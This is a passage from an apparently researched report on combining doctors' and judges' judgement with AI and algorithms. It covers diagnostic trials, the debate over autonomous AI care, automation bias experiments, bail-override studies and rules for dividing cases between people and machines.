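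*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that differences in the tasks, the information available or the scoring could explain why the two trials disagree. Scoring is a serious concern in the management trial, where doctors earned marks for each reasonable point and lost none for wrong ones. A longer answer could therefore score higher without being better, and GPT-4 tends to write at length. The best decision also varied with the patient. According to Goh and colleagues, a two-centimetre growth in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but for repeated scans if the patient does not have long to live.

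The emergency-department results come from the study mentioned earlier, in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on several reasoning tasks. Peter Brodeur and colleagues, who published it in *Science* in 2026, used the unedited records of 76 patients as they stood on arrival, at the first contact with a doctor and on admission. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67 per cent of patients on arrival, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior doctors. Its lead over the better doctor amounts to about nine patients, so chance may account for some of it. Narang reports that the model matched or beat the doctors at each stage and that its lead was widest on arrival, when there was least information.

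The study answers the common objection that models do well only on cases written for examinations. It doesn't show whether doctors would be more accurate with the model's help, because the emergency-department comparison was between separate opinions from doctors and the model. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the result doesn't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". He sees the model as a second set of eyes, and argues that it depends on a doctor to examine the patient, notice hesitation in the patient's voice and phone other people for information. In the study, o1-preview worked from text that a nurse or doctor had written about each patient.

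A program that dealt directly with patients would have to obtain that information itself. A trial in *Nature Medicine* examined a related problem by having 1,298 members of the public use chatbots for health decisions. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian news article about the research, most patients could not communicate with the models well enough to benefit from the models' medical knowledge. A model's score on a complete written case may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with a frightened patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. The finding is also a reason for caution about teams of people and machines, because the people in the trial were using the models for help.

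### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026, four writers argued in JAMA, a leading medical journal, that doctors should prepare to hand over some of these decisions altogether. They were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the technology investor Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs an online clinic. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), makes three main claims:

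1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases.
2. Its lead will grow, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.

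They conclude that a doctor who stays involved to correct the AI's mistakes is likely to make its performance worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence for the first claim. In 159 simulated consultations, the doctors who judged the results preferred Google's system AMIE to human physicians. They rated its questions about symptoms favourably 97 per cent of the time and the physicians' questions 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302 cases. A Microsoft system was right roughly four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues,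 textbooks or the internet.

One of their examples involved real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is a narrow task, and frequent blood-sugar readings show whether the last dose was right. That makes it a good candidate for automation but a poor guide to how a program would handle an unexplained pain.

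Emanuel and his co-authors base the third claim largely on the 2024 meta-analysis, particularly the losses it found where AI was stronger. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports from the same kind of evidence that clinicians with AI were seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half the teams, though still a sizeable minority, beat both clinicians alone and AI alone.

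One suggested reason that doctors make AI worse is that they reject good advice. About 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found that people distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and experts distrust them most. Chess is a precedent for letting the machine decide alone. For some years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone, but by 2017 they no longer could. The comparison is imperfect because both chess players see the whole board and the rules settle who has won, whereas a doctor may know something about a patient that the program doesn't.

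Some of the essay's authors would benefit if hospitals accepted their conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Khosla Ventures' related essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, mentions Vinod Khosla's investment in his son's company and adds that doctors there supervise the AI. These interests are a reason to check how the first essay's authors chose their evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, notes that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but they support their own case with a 92 per cent score from GPT-4, which is also out of date.

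They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and mention studies in which doctors did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

### The replies

Many doctors objected to the essay, but some of them thought its prediction was plausible. Vinay Prasad called it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors and that adding a doctor will make those decisions worse. Robert Wachter, whose book had argued that the best care would come from doctors with AI, agreed that the doctor sometimes makes the result worse, according to TecnoAndroid.

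The American Medical Association, which represents physicians and has its own interest in their future role, disagreed more strongly. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. A patient might prefer a human doctor even knowing that the program was more accurate, so this question doesn't address the claim about accuracy. Whyte also challenged that claim directly, pointing out that many of the studies were simulations, that some did not conceal from the judges whether a doctor or an AI had produced an answer, and that not all of them supported the essay's conclusion.

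The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real medical practice (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel accepts that there have been too few real-world studies, but says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding them back. He has a point, since hospitals can hardly study a practice they have no lawful or affordable way to try. This explains why the evidence is missing, but we still don't know what it would show.

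*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes a more specific criticism, based on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals have often measured whether doctors carried out a recommended step, then found that doing it more often did not make patients healthier. Most of the studies in the JAMA essay measure steps of this kind, such as asking the right questions or choosing the right test. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

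The Kenyan result weakens the case for AI alone, because it shows that better answers on paper need not lead to better health. But supporters of keeping a doctor involved can't assume that doing so helps patients either. The trial tested clinicians with AI, the arrangement that the American Medical Association defends, and their patients did no better on its main measure than patients of clinicians without AI.

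Other critics question whether the experiments gave doctors a fair chance. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it, but notes that many participants had never used an advanced system. Doctors might do better with training or a different division of the work. Most of the experiments showed people the AI's answer and left them to decide.

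### Whether an improving machine leaves room for a person

The simplest argument for Emanuel's position is arithmetic. He told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. Suppose a doctor catches half of a program's mistakes. The table shows how many right answers the doctor can overrule in 10,000 cases before doing more harm than good.

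| Program's accuracy | Mistakes the program makes | Mistakes the doctor catches | Right answers the doctor can overrule before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,200 | 600 | 600 of 8,800 (6.8%) |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 250 of 9,500 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 9,900 (0.5%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 9,990 (0.05%) |

Doctors often overrule more than this. In the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the radiologists kept their own wrong answer in 19 per cent of the cases where the machine was right. The endoscopists who achieved synergy did so in only 3 per cent of such cases, but even that would be too many with a program that was right 99 per cent of the time. Unless doctors become much more selective as programs improve, their corrections will eventually lower overall accuracy.

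But doctors could become more selective. One who overruled the program only in broken-leg cases, such as a patient with unrecorded falls, might stay within the limit even with a very accurate program. Like the theorem on synergy, the table also treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose the program is right 99 per cent of the time, and a doctor prevents 50 missed strokes but adds 80 unnecessary scans. Accuracy falls from 99 to 98.7 per cent, but most patients would probably prefer the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about keeping people involved where they can prevent rare but very serious errors.

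The claim that AI alone must beat any combination of doctor and AI once it is "consistently" better is also ambiguous. Donahue and colleagues' model supports the claim if "consistently" means for every kind of patient. But the studies in the JAMA essay mostly report averages, and a program that is better on average can still do worse on unusual cases, as the essay acknowledges. A doctor who could recognise those cases would improve on the program's results.

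The 2024 meta-analysis's figure of −0.54 is an average over very different experiments, nearly all of which gave the person the final decision, so it does not show that every combination with a stronger machine does worse than the machine alone. In Yáñez and colleagues' neuroscience test, adding a person helped even though the models were more accurate. A regression combined the answers, so the person could not overrule a better one. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements.

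The average loss changes who should have to provide the evidence. If a hospital has good evidence that a program alone is better for its patients, it shouldn't assume that adding a doctor will make care safer. Whoever wants the doctor there should show that the doctor's corrections help, or that they prevent the errors that matter most. The hospital can get this evidence from the kind of case records described earlier. If it has only the program's scores on written cases, whoever wants to remove the doctor should have to provide the evidence.

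Even the first step of the JAMA essay's argument is in doubt for the doctor with two conflicting stroke trials. The essay's five tasks include prescribing according to guidelines, but not drawing a conclusion when the studies behind a guideline disagree. In MedEvidence, clinicians did better than the best model on questions of that kind, though the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need evidence that a model beats doctors at this task before applying the essay's conclusion to it.

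## When people correct the machine and when they follow it into error

A doctor can improve on a program only by noticing when it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians notice a program's errors when they can see the evidence. They recruited physicians online, asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, and showed them 60 fictitious patients one at a time. Half the patients had an AI label of "highly sensitive" to the drug, and half had a label of "lowly sensitive". The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether that patient recovered.

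The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, from 20 to 70 per cent, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

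| Drug and patient's label | Patients treated | Average rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Trusting the labels was reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. But after 60 outcomes they still believed that the drug worked better for one group, and those in the second experiment also believed that an ineffective drug worked. In the first experiment, the physicians withheld the drug from so many "lowly sensitive" patients that about seven fewer out of 30 would have recovered, compared with about two fewer among the "highly sensitive".

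This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The mistake was harder to spot than it sounds, though, because the physicians' own choices about whom to treat affected how many patients recovered. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. The gap exists only because more of the first group got the drug, but a physician who just counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

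In the second experiment, the two groups had the same number of recoveries, but a physician would typically see 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, and only eight "lowly sensitive" ones. Physicians could discover that the drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the average physician left just six or seven of the "highly sensitive" group untreated. The ratings for that group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may therefore have judged the drug by treated patients alone, and some may have thought that this was what "effectiveness" meant. Neither explanation accounts for the lower ratings in the "lowly sensitive" group, where treated patients did just as well.

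Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more highly. Vinas and colleagues think that treating more patients may have raised their ratings, but physicians who already believed in the drug would also have prescribed it more. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how often they treated patients, so a hospital could not count on sceptical physicians to catch such a mistake.

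The task was artificial. In practice, doctors know a patient's history and usually know whether a program has passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether theirs had. But the physicians received a clear result after every decision, which is far better feedback than most doctors get.

### Whether wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a machine

Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, which did not stress that the labels came from an AI, so people might trust any official-looking label. A trial with a language model also raises this possibility.

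In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

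Doctors with the altered recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model. If the three altered cases accounted for the whole 14-point difference, the loss was about 28 points on each.

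The trial had no group working without GPT-4o, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from the altered advice. The doctors who received that advice got correct help on three cases, while the other doctors got it on six. Part of the difference may therefore come from the correct help the first group missed, and only the rest from their being misled.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken laboratory report would presumably lower a doctor's score too. If they are right, the trial confirms that doctors depend on their information but shows little about machines in particular. Testing the objection requires giving doctors the same information from different sources.

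*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians from more than a fifth of the country's clinics. Each physician read six fictional cases of a suspected urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the chance that the patient had an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then made a new estimate. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see results from either a dipstick, the strip that doctors routinely dip in urine, or an AI tool that used the patient's records.

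Physicians in both groups learned that the result was positive for 80 per cent of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 60 per cent of uninfected ones (its specificity). Only the label differed, so a physician who followed the statistics would have responded to both sources the same way.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by 10.9 after an AI result, 41 per cent less. They did not seem to think the dipstick was more accurate than the researchers had stated, because their own earlier estimates of its accuracy were slightly lower.

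The AI label had the most effect on how physicians responded to negative results. With these figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so a negative result should change a physician's mind more. The table applies the researchers' estimates to a physician who initially puts the probability of infection at 50 per cent.

| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI tool |
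|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians interpreted the dipstick results almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues think this is because medical schools teach that a negative result for white blood cells helps rule out an infection. The physicians had learned no such rule for the AI tool, and giving them its sensitivity and specificity was not enough. They adjusted their estimates by about the same amount after a positive AI result as after a negative one, as if the two carried the same weight.

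This affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians who had the AI tool were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription than those who had the dipstick. The two groups showed no such difference in starting a prescription after a positive result.

Much of the average difference came from physicians who hardly used the tool. About a third of the physicians in the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7 per cent in the dipstick group. Danish records show that these physicians came from clinics that used video and email consultations less, but they prescribed no better or worse than other physicians. They were more likely to mention distrust of the tool or how little they could see of how it worked. Physicians who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the additional data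 behind it. None of them raised liability, which might be a greater concern outside Denmark.

The Danish results partly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The AI label made doctors respond less, when it should have made them respond more if AI advice had a special influence on them. But the experiment compared a new tool with a familiar test, so physicians might have been just as wary of any new test. It also did not examine errors, since the fictional patients had no true diagnosis. The plus or minus sign came without reasons, whereas GPT-4o gives a fluent argument with its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

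### Good advice underused and counted twice

The Danish physicians erred mainly by underusing a result that was as informative as one they trusted. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. Separately, the researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

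The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of patients with and without an abnormality, the AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information that the AI's predictions lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions left the radiologists' accuracy unchanged on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their errors by 4 per cent. They did use the predictions, since their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to them. The predictions helped when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability but did harm when its prediction was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

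Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, an error the researchers call "automation neglect". The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both drew on the same image.

A radiologist can give an AI's prediction too little weight and still move too far towards a diagnosis. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the AI's prediction from the same image is also 30 per cent. If the AI has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the right answer is still 30 per cent. But because 30 per cent is well above the usual 10, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate, to 62 per cent by Bayes' rule. A radiologist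 who gives the prediction only half that weight will still reach 46 per cent, which is too high.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist whose only error is to underweight the AI's prediction still does better with it than without it. The prediction can make the radiologist worse off when they treat evidence they share with the AI as independent, which explains how an uncertain prediction can do harm. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect, both in the radiologists' data and in a separate experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability.

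The Danish physicians counted evidence twice even when the researchers warned them. In three further cases, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told some physicians, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and told others that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. Correct reasoning would have made the first group's change 7.3 percentage points smaller, on average.

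### Judging overrides when half the outcomes are missing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions on a large scale in an American city. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they must release most people while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates or arrests for new crimes. An algorithm predicts each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and the judges often override it.

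It is hard to tell whether these overrides help because misconduct is visible only among people whom a judge released. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains 20 of them. If the other 80 mostly behave well, their behaviour doesn't show whether the 20 were dangerous. When a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the outcome can be observed, so judges may hear about their mistaken releases but never about their mistaken detentions. Similarly, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn what it would have shown, and the hospital's record of past overrides will lack that result too.

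Angelova and colleagues filled the gap by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. In a hypothetical group with risk scores below some cut-off, a judge who releases 70 per cent sees misconduct in 10 per cent of those released, one who releases 80 per cent sees it in 11 per cent, and one who releases 90 per cent sees it in 12 per cent. Extending the trend suggests that if the algorithm decided alone and released everyone below the cut-off, about 13 per cent would commit misconduct.

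The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm, setting its cut-off to release the same share of defendants as the judge did. Otherwise, a lenient judge would look worse than a strict one just for releasing more people, even if both were equally good at telling who was dangerous.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. Whether overrides helped in this court depended on the judge, and a single average for "judges with an algorithm" would have hidden that difference.

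These figures depend on extending a trend to defendants whom no judge released. The researchers got similar results when they extended the trend in other ways, including one that went only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for everyone else. The researchers also assume that judges should care only about misconduct, which matches the law in that city. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

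How often judges follow a recommendation is a poor guide to whether they believe it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One possible reason is that the recommendation makes a mistake less risky for the judge, who can point to the algorithm's advice if a released defendant reoffends.

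Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public pressure had made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making them noticeably better at using it.

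### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants whose records looked much the same. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's release decisions using only the recorded information. The successful judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered was useful. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, just as most of the clinical psychologists in Goldberg's research did worse than models of their own judgements.

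In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that the less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also reacted more strongly after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable benefit.

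A successful override therefore resembles Meehl's broken leg, in that the algorithm's data lacked a relevant fact. But the less successful judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, and using them made their decisions worse. Before overriding a program, a doctor should be able to name the missing fact and explain why it changes this patient's risk. The doctor could cite two falls over the winter that were missing from the program's data, but not a bad outcome in yesterday's patient.

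#### Experience and explanations

The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but fewer had worked in law enforcement. In medicine, however, experience seems to help people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

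| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little advantage for the experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training protected radiologists in a simulated breast-imaging task, though its sample of about 20 residents was too small to estimate by how much.

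Experience also changes the effect of an explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong, the largest gain and the largest loss in the study.

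If both figures are in percentage points, an AI would have to be right in more than about 62 per cent of cases for its explanations to help laypeople overall. Even then, patients with conditions it gets wrong would be worse off. The physicians' accuracy held steady when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

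This partly answers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The source of a mistake may matter less than how persuasively it is defended, and language models can produce a fluent defence of almost any answer. Yet the physicians' steadiness is hard to reconcile with the 14-point loss in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. A physician can check the AI's explanation of a skin condition against the picture, while the doctors in Pakistan had only a written case. Those doctors could also read the model's advice before forming an opinion. In Xu's study, physicians who saw the AI's answer before making their own judgement became more deferential too, especially when the answer came with an explanation. One remedy a hospital can build into its procedures is to have physicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

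#### Feedback

The experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined suggested that people use AI better when they find out which of their answers were right. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues got feedback after all 60 patients but learned almost nothing about the AI's mistake, perhaps because their feedback was less informative. In a diagnostic task, people who override the AI and are told their answer was wrong know that the override failed. A patient's recovery does not show whether the label was right, because the patient might have recovered without the drug.

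To learn from recoveries, a physician needs to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. Someone who always follows the labels will have few patients to compare. The physicians would have found the error sooner if they had treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients and fewer of the "highly sensitive" ones. Their patients were fictional, and doing this with real patients would be hard to justify outside a trial. A single doctor's experience is therefore a weak check on a program that influences whom the doctor treats, and a hospital would do better to pool the records of many doctors who made different choices.

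The same problem may explain why experience did not help the judges. They never see what detained defendants would have done if released, so a judge who detains too many people can continue for decades without seeing any evidence of the mistake.

#### Loss of skill

Overriding a program well depends on skills that a person may lose by relying on it. The JAMA essay predicted this loss and used it as an argument for removing doctors from some decisions. There is little direct evidence for it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about trainees' declining diagnostic reasoning come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. It also describes experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis at the time, though its convenience may lead trainees to produce fewer ideas of their own.

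An experienced doctor who relies on a program might forget a skill, but a trainee who always works with one might never acquire it. The mammogram results make the second possibility more worrying, because the least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. If radiologists need years of independent practice to learn to resist such suggestions, a hospital that gives every trainee a program could raise its accuracy now but have fewer people able to correct the program later.

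That inference is uncertain because the studies compare people with different amounts of experience and do not follow anyone over time. The experienced group might differ in other ways, for instance if weaker radiologists leave the profession. Doctors might also learn from a good program, as chess players learn from computers, which could raise their unaided accuracy. But they might also pick up the program's mistakes and become less able to correct them. To measure either effect, researchers would need to test the same doctors without the program, before they start using it and again a year or two later, on both ordinary cases and cases where it is known to fail.

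## Ways of dividing the work between person and machine

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw the machine's answer for every case and then decided whether to follow it. A hospital can instead send doctors only some of the cases, decide whether the doctor's opinion or the machine's comes first, show doctors the evidence without a recommendation, or assign people and machines to different stages of the work.

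### Sending some cases to a person

A deferral rule sends a case to the person when the person is more likely than the machine to be right, by enough to justify asking. Suppose a hospital has 800 routine cases and 200 with conflicting evidence. The machine is right on 95 per cent of the routine cases and the person on 90 per cent. On the cases with conflicting evidence, the machine is right on 60 per cent and the person on 75 per cent.

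| Who handles the cases | Routine cases right | Conflicting cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 760 | 120 | 880 (88%) |
| Person alone | 720 | 150 | 870 (87%) |
| Machine takes routine cases, person takes the rest | 760 | 150 | 910 (91%) |

The doctors' workload has to be measured in the same units as accuracy. If the hospital would accept one extra error to spare its doctors ten cases, referring a case to them is justified only if it prevents more than 0.1 errors on average. Doctors make 0.15 fewer errors than the machine per conflicting case, so the machine should still refer those cases. If the hospital would accept one extra error to spare them five cases, the threshold rises to 0.2 and the machine should handle every case itself.

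The hospital must also tell the two kinds of case apart before anyone knows the answers. If it misroutes a tenth of each group, it gets seven fewer right answers, for a total of 903. The advantage over the machine disappears when it misroutes about 43 per cent of each group. Tossing a coin would misroute 50 per cent, so a rule only slightly better than chance can beat the machine on accuracy. At 43 per cent, though, the doctors would handle about 457 cases instead of 200, with no gain in accuracy.

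A language model might sort the cases. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether sources conflicted over a claim 93 per cent of the time, and a rule with that error rate would get about 905 cases right. The assumption that doctors do better than machines when evidence conflicts is weaker, because the clinicians' lead on MedEvidence could be due to chance. A hospital would have to measure how its own doctors do on such cases.

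Early systems used the machine's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) describes CheXMax, which diagnosed pneumonia by itself when its confidence was high, in more than half the test X-rays. A group of radiologists working together diagnosed the rest. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone. But low confidence is a reason to ask a person only if the person does better on those cases, and both may misdiagnose a blurred X-ray.

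CoDoC, a system from 2023, also used a diagnostic AI's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the AI or defer to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* cites it as a precedent for a system that stages liver scarring from scans. In that study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 per cent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.92 on scans from the original source and lower, at 0.86 and 0.87, on two outside sets.

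#### When the person should also see the machine's advice

In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta consider a third option, in which a person handles the case with the machine's advice. They used data from a 2019 experiment in which online participants sorted 100 images into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. The AI classified 77 correctly. The researchers used the AI's confidence to estimate how well people would do on each image, with and without its advice, and simulated the best allocation. In this allocation, the AI took the 64 easiest images, one person with advice took each of the next 16, and groups of four or five people without advice took each of the 20 hardest.

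The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over giving every image to one unaided person.

| Arrangement | All images | Where the AI was much stronger | Where people and AI found the same images hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.9 | 25.9 | 9.4 |
| Person with advice on every image | 11.7 | 21.5 | 8.4 |
| Best allocation | 19.5 | 25.6 | 9.1 |

Allocating the images helped a lot overall, but did no better than the AI alone where the AI was much stronger or where people and the AI struggled with the same images. The overall gain is probably overestimated, because the researchers tested the allocation on the same 100 images they used to work it out. Showing people the AI's confidence along with its advice did not help. They put less weight on its wrong answers, but also slightly less on its right ones.

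Fügener and colleagues also derive conditions under which advice is worthwhile, which a hospital could apply to its 1,000 cases. Let r be the share of correct advice that people accept when they would otherwise be wrong, and w the share of wrong advice they accept when they would otherwise be right. Let R be the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. A person with advice does better than a person alone if R > w / r, and the machine alone does better than a person with advice if R > (1 − w) / (1 − r).

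If r is 0.6 and w is 0.2, the two limits are 0.33 and 2. For routine cases R is 2.1, which is above the upper limit, so the machine should work alone. For conflicting cases R is 0.5, which is between the limits, so the doctor should see the machine's advice, and accuracy on these cases would rise from 75 to 78 per cent. But the radiologists in the knee study accepted only 16.2 per cent of correct advice and 9.4 per cent of wrong advice. With those figures the lower limit rises to 0.58, and doctors would do slightly better on the conflicting cases without the advice. These calculations assume that, within each group of cases, the machine is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong than when the person is right.

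### Breast screening

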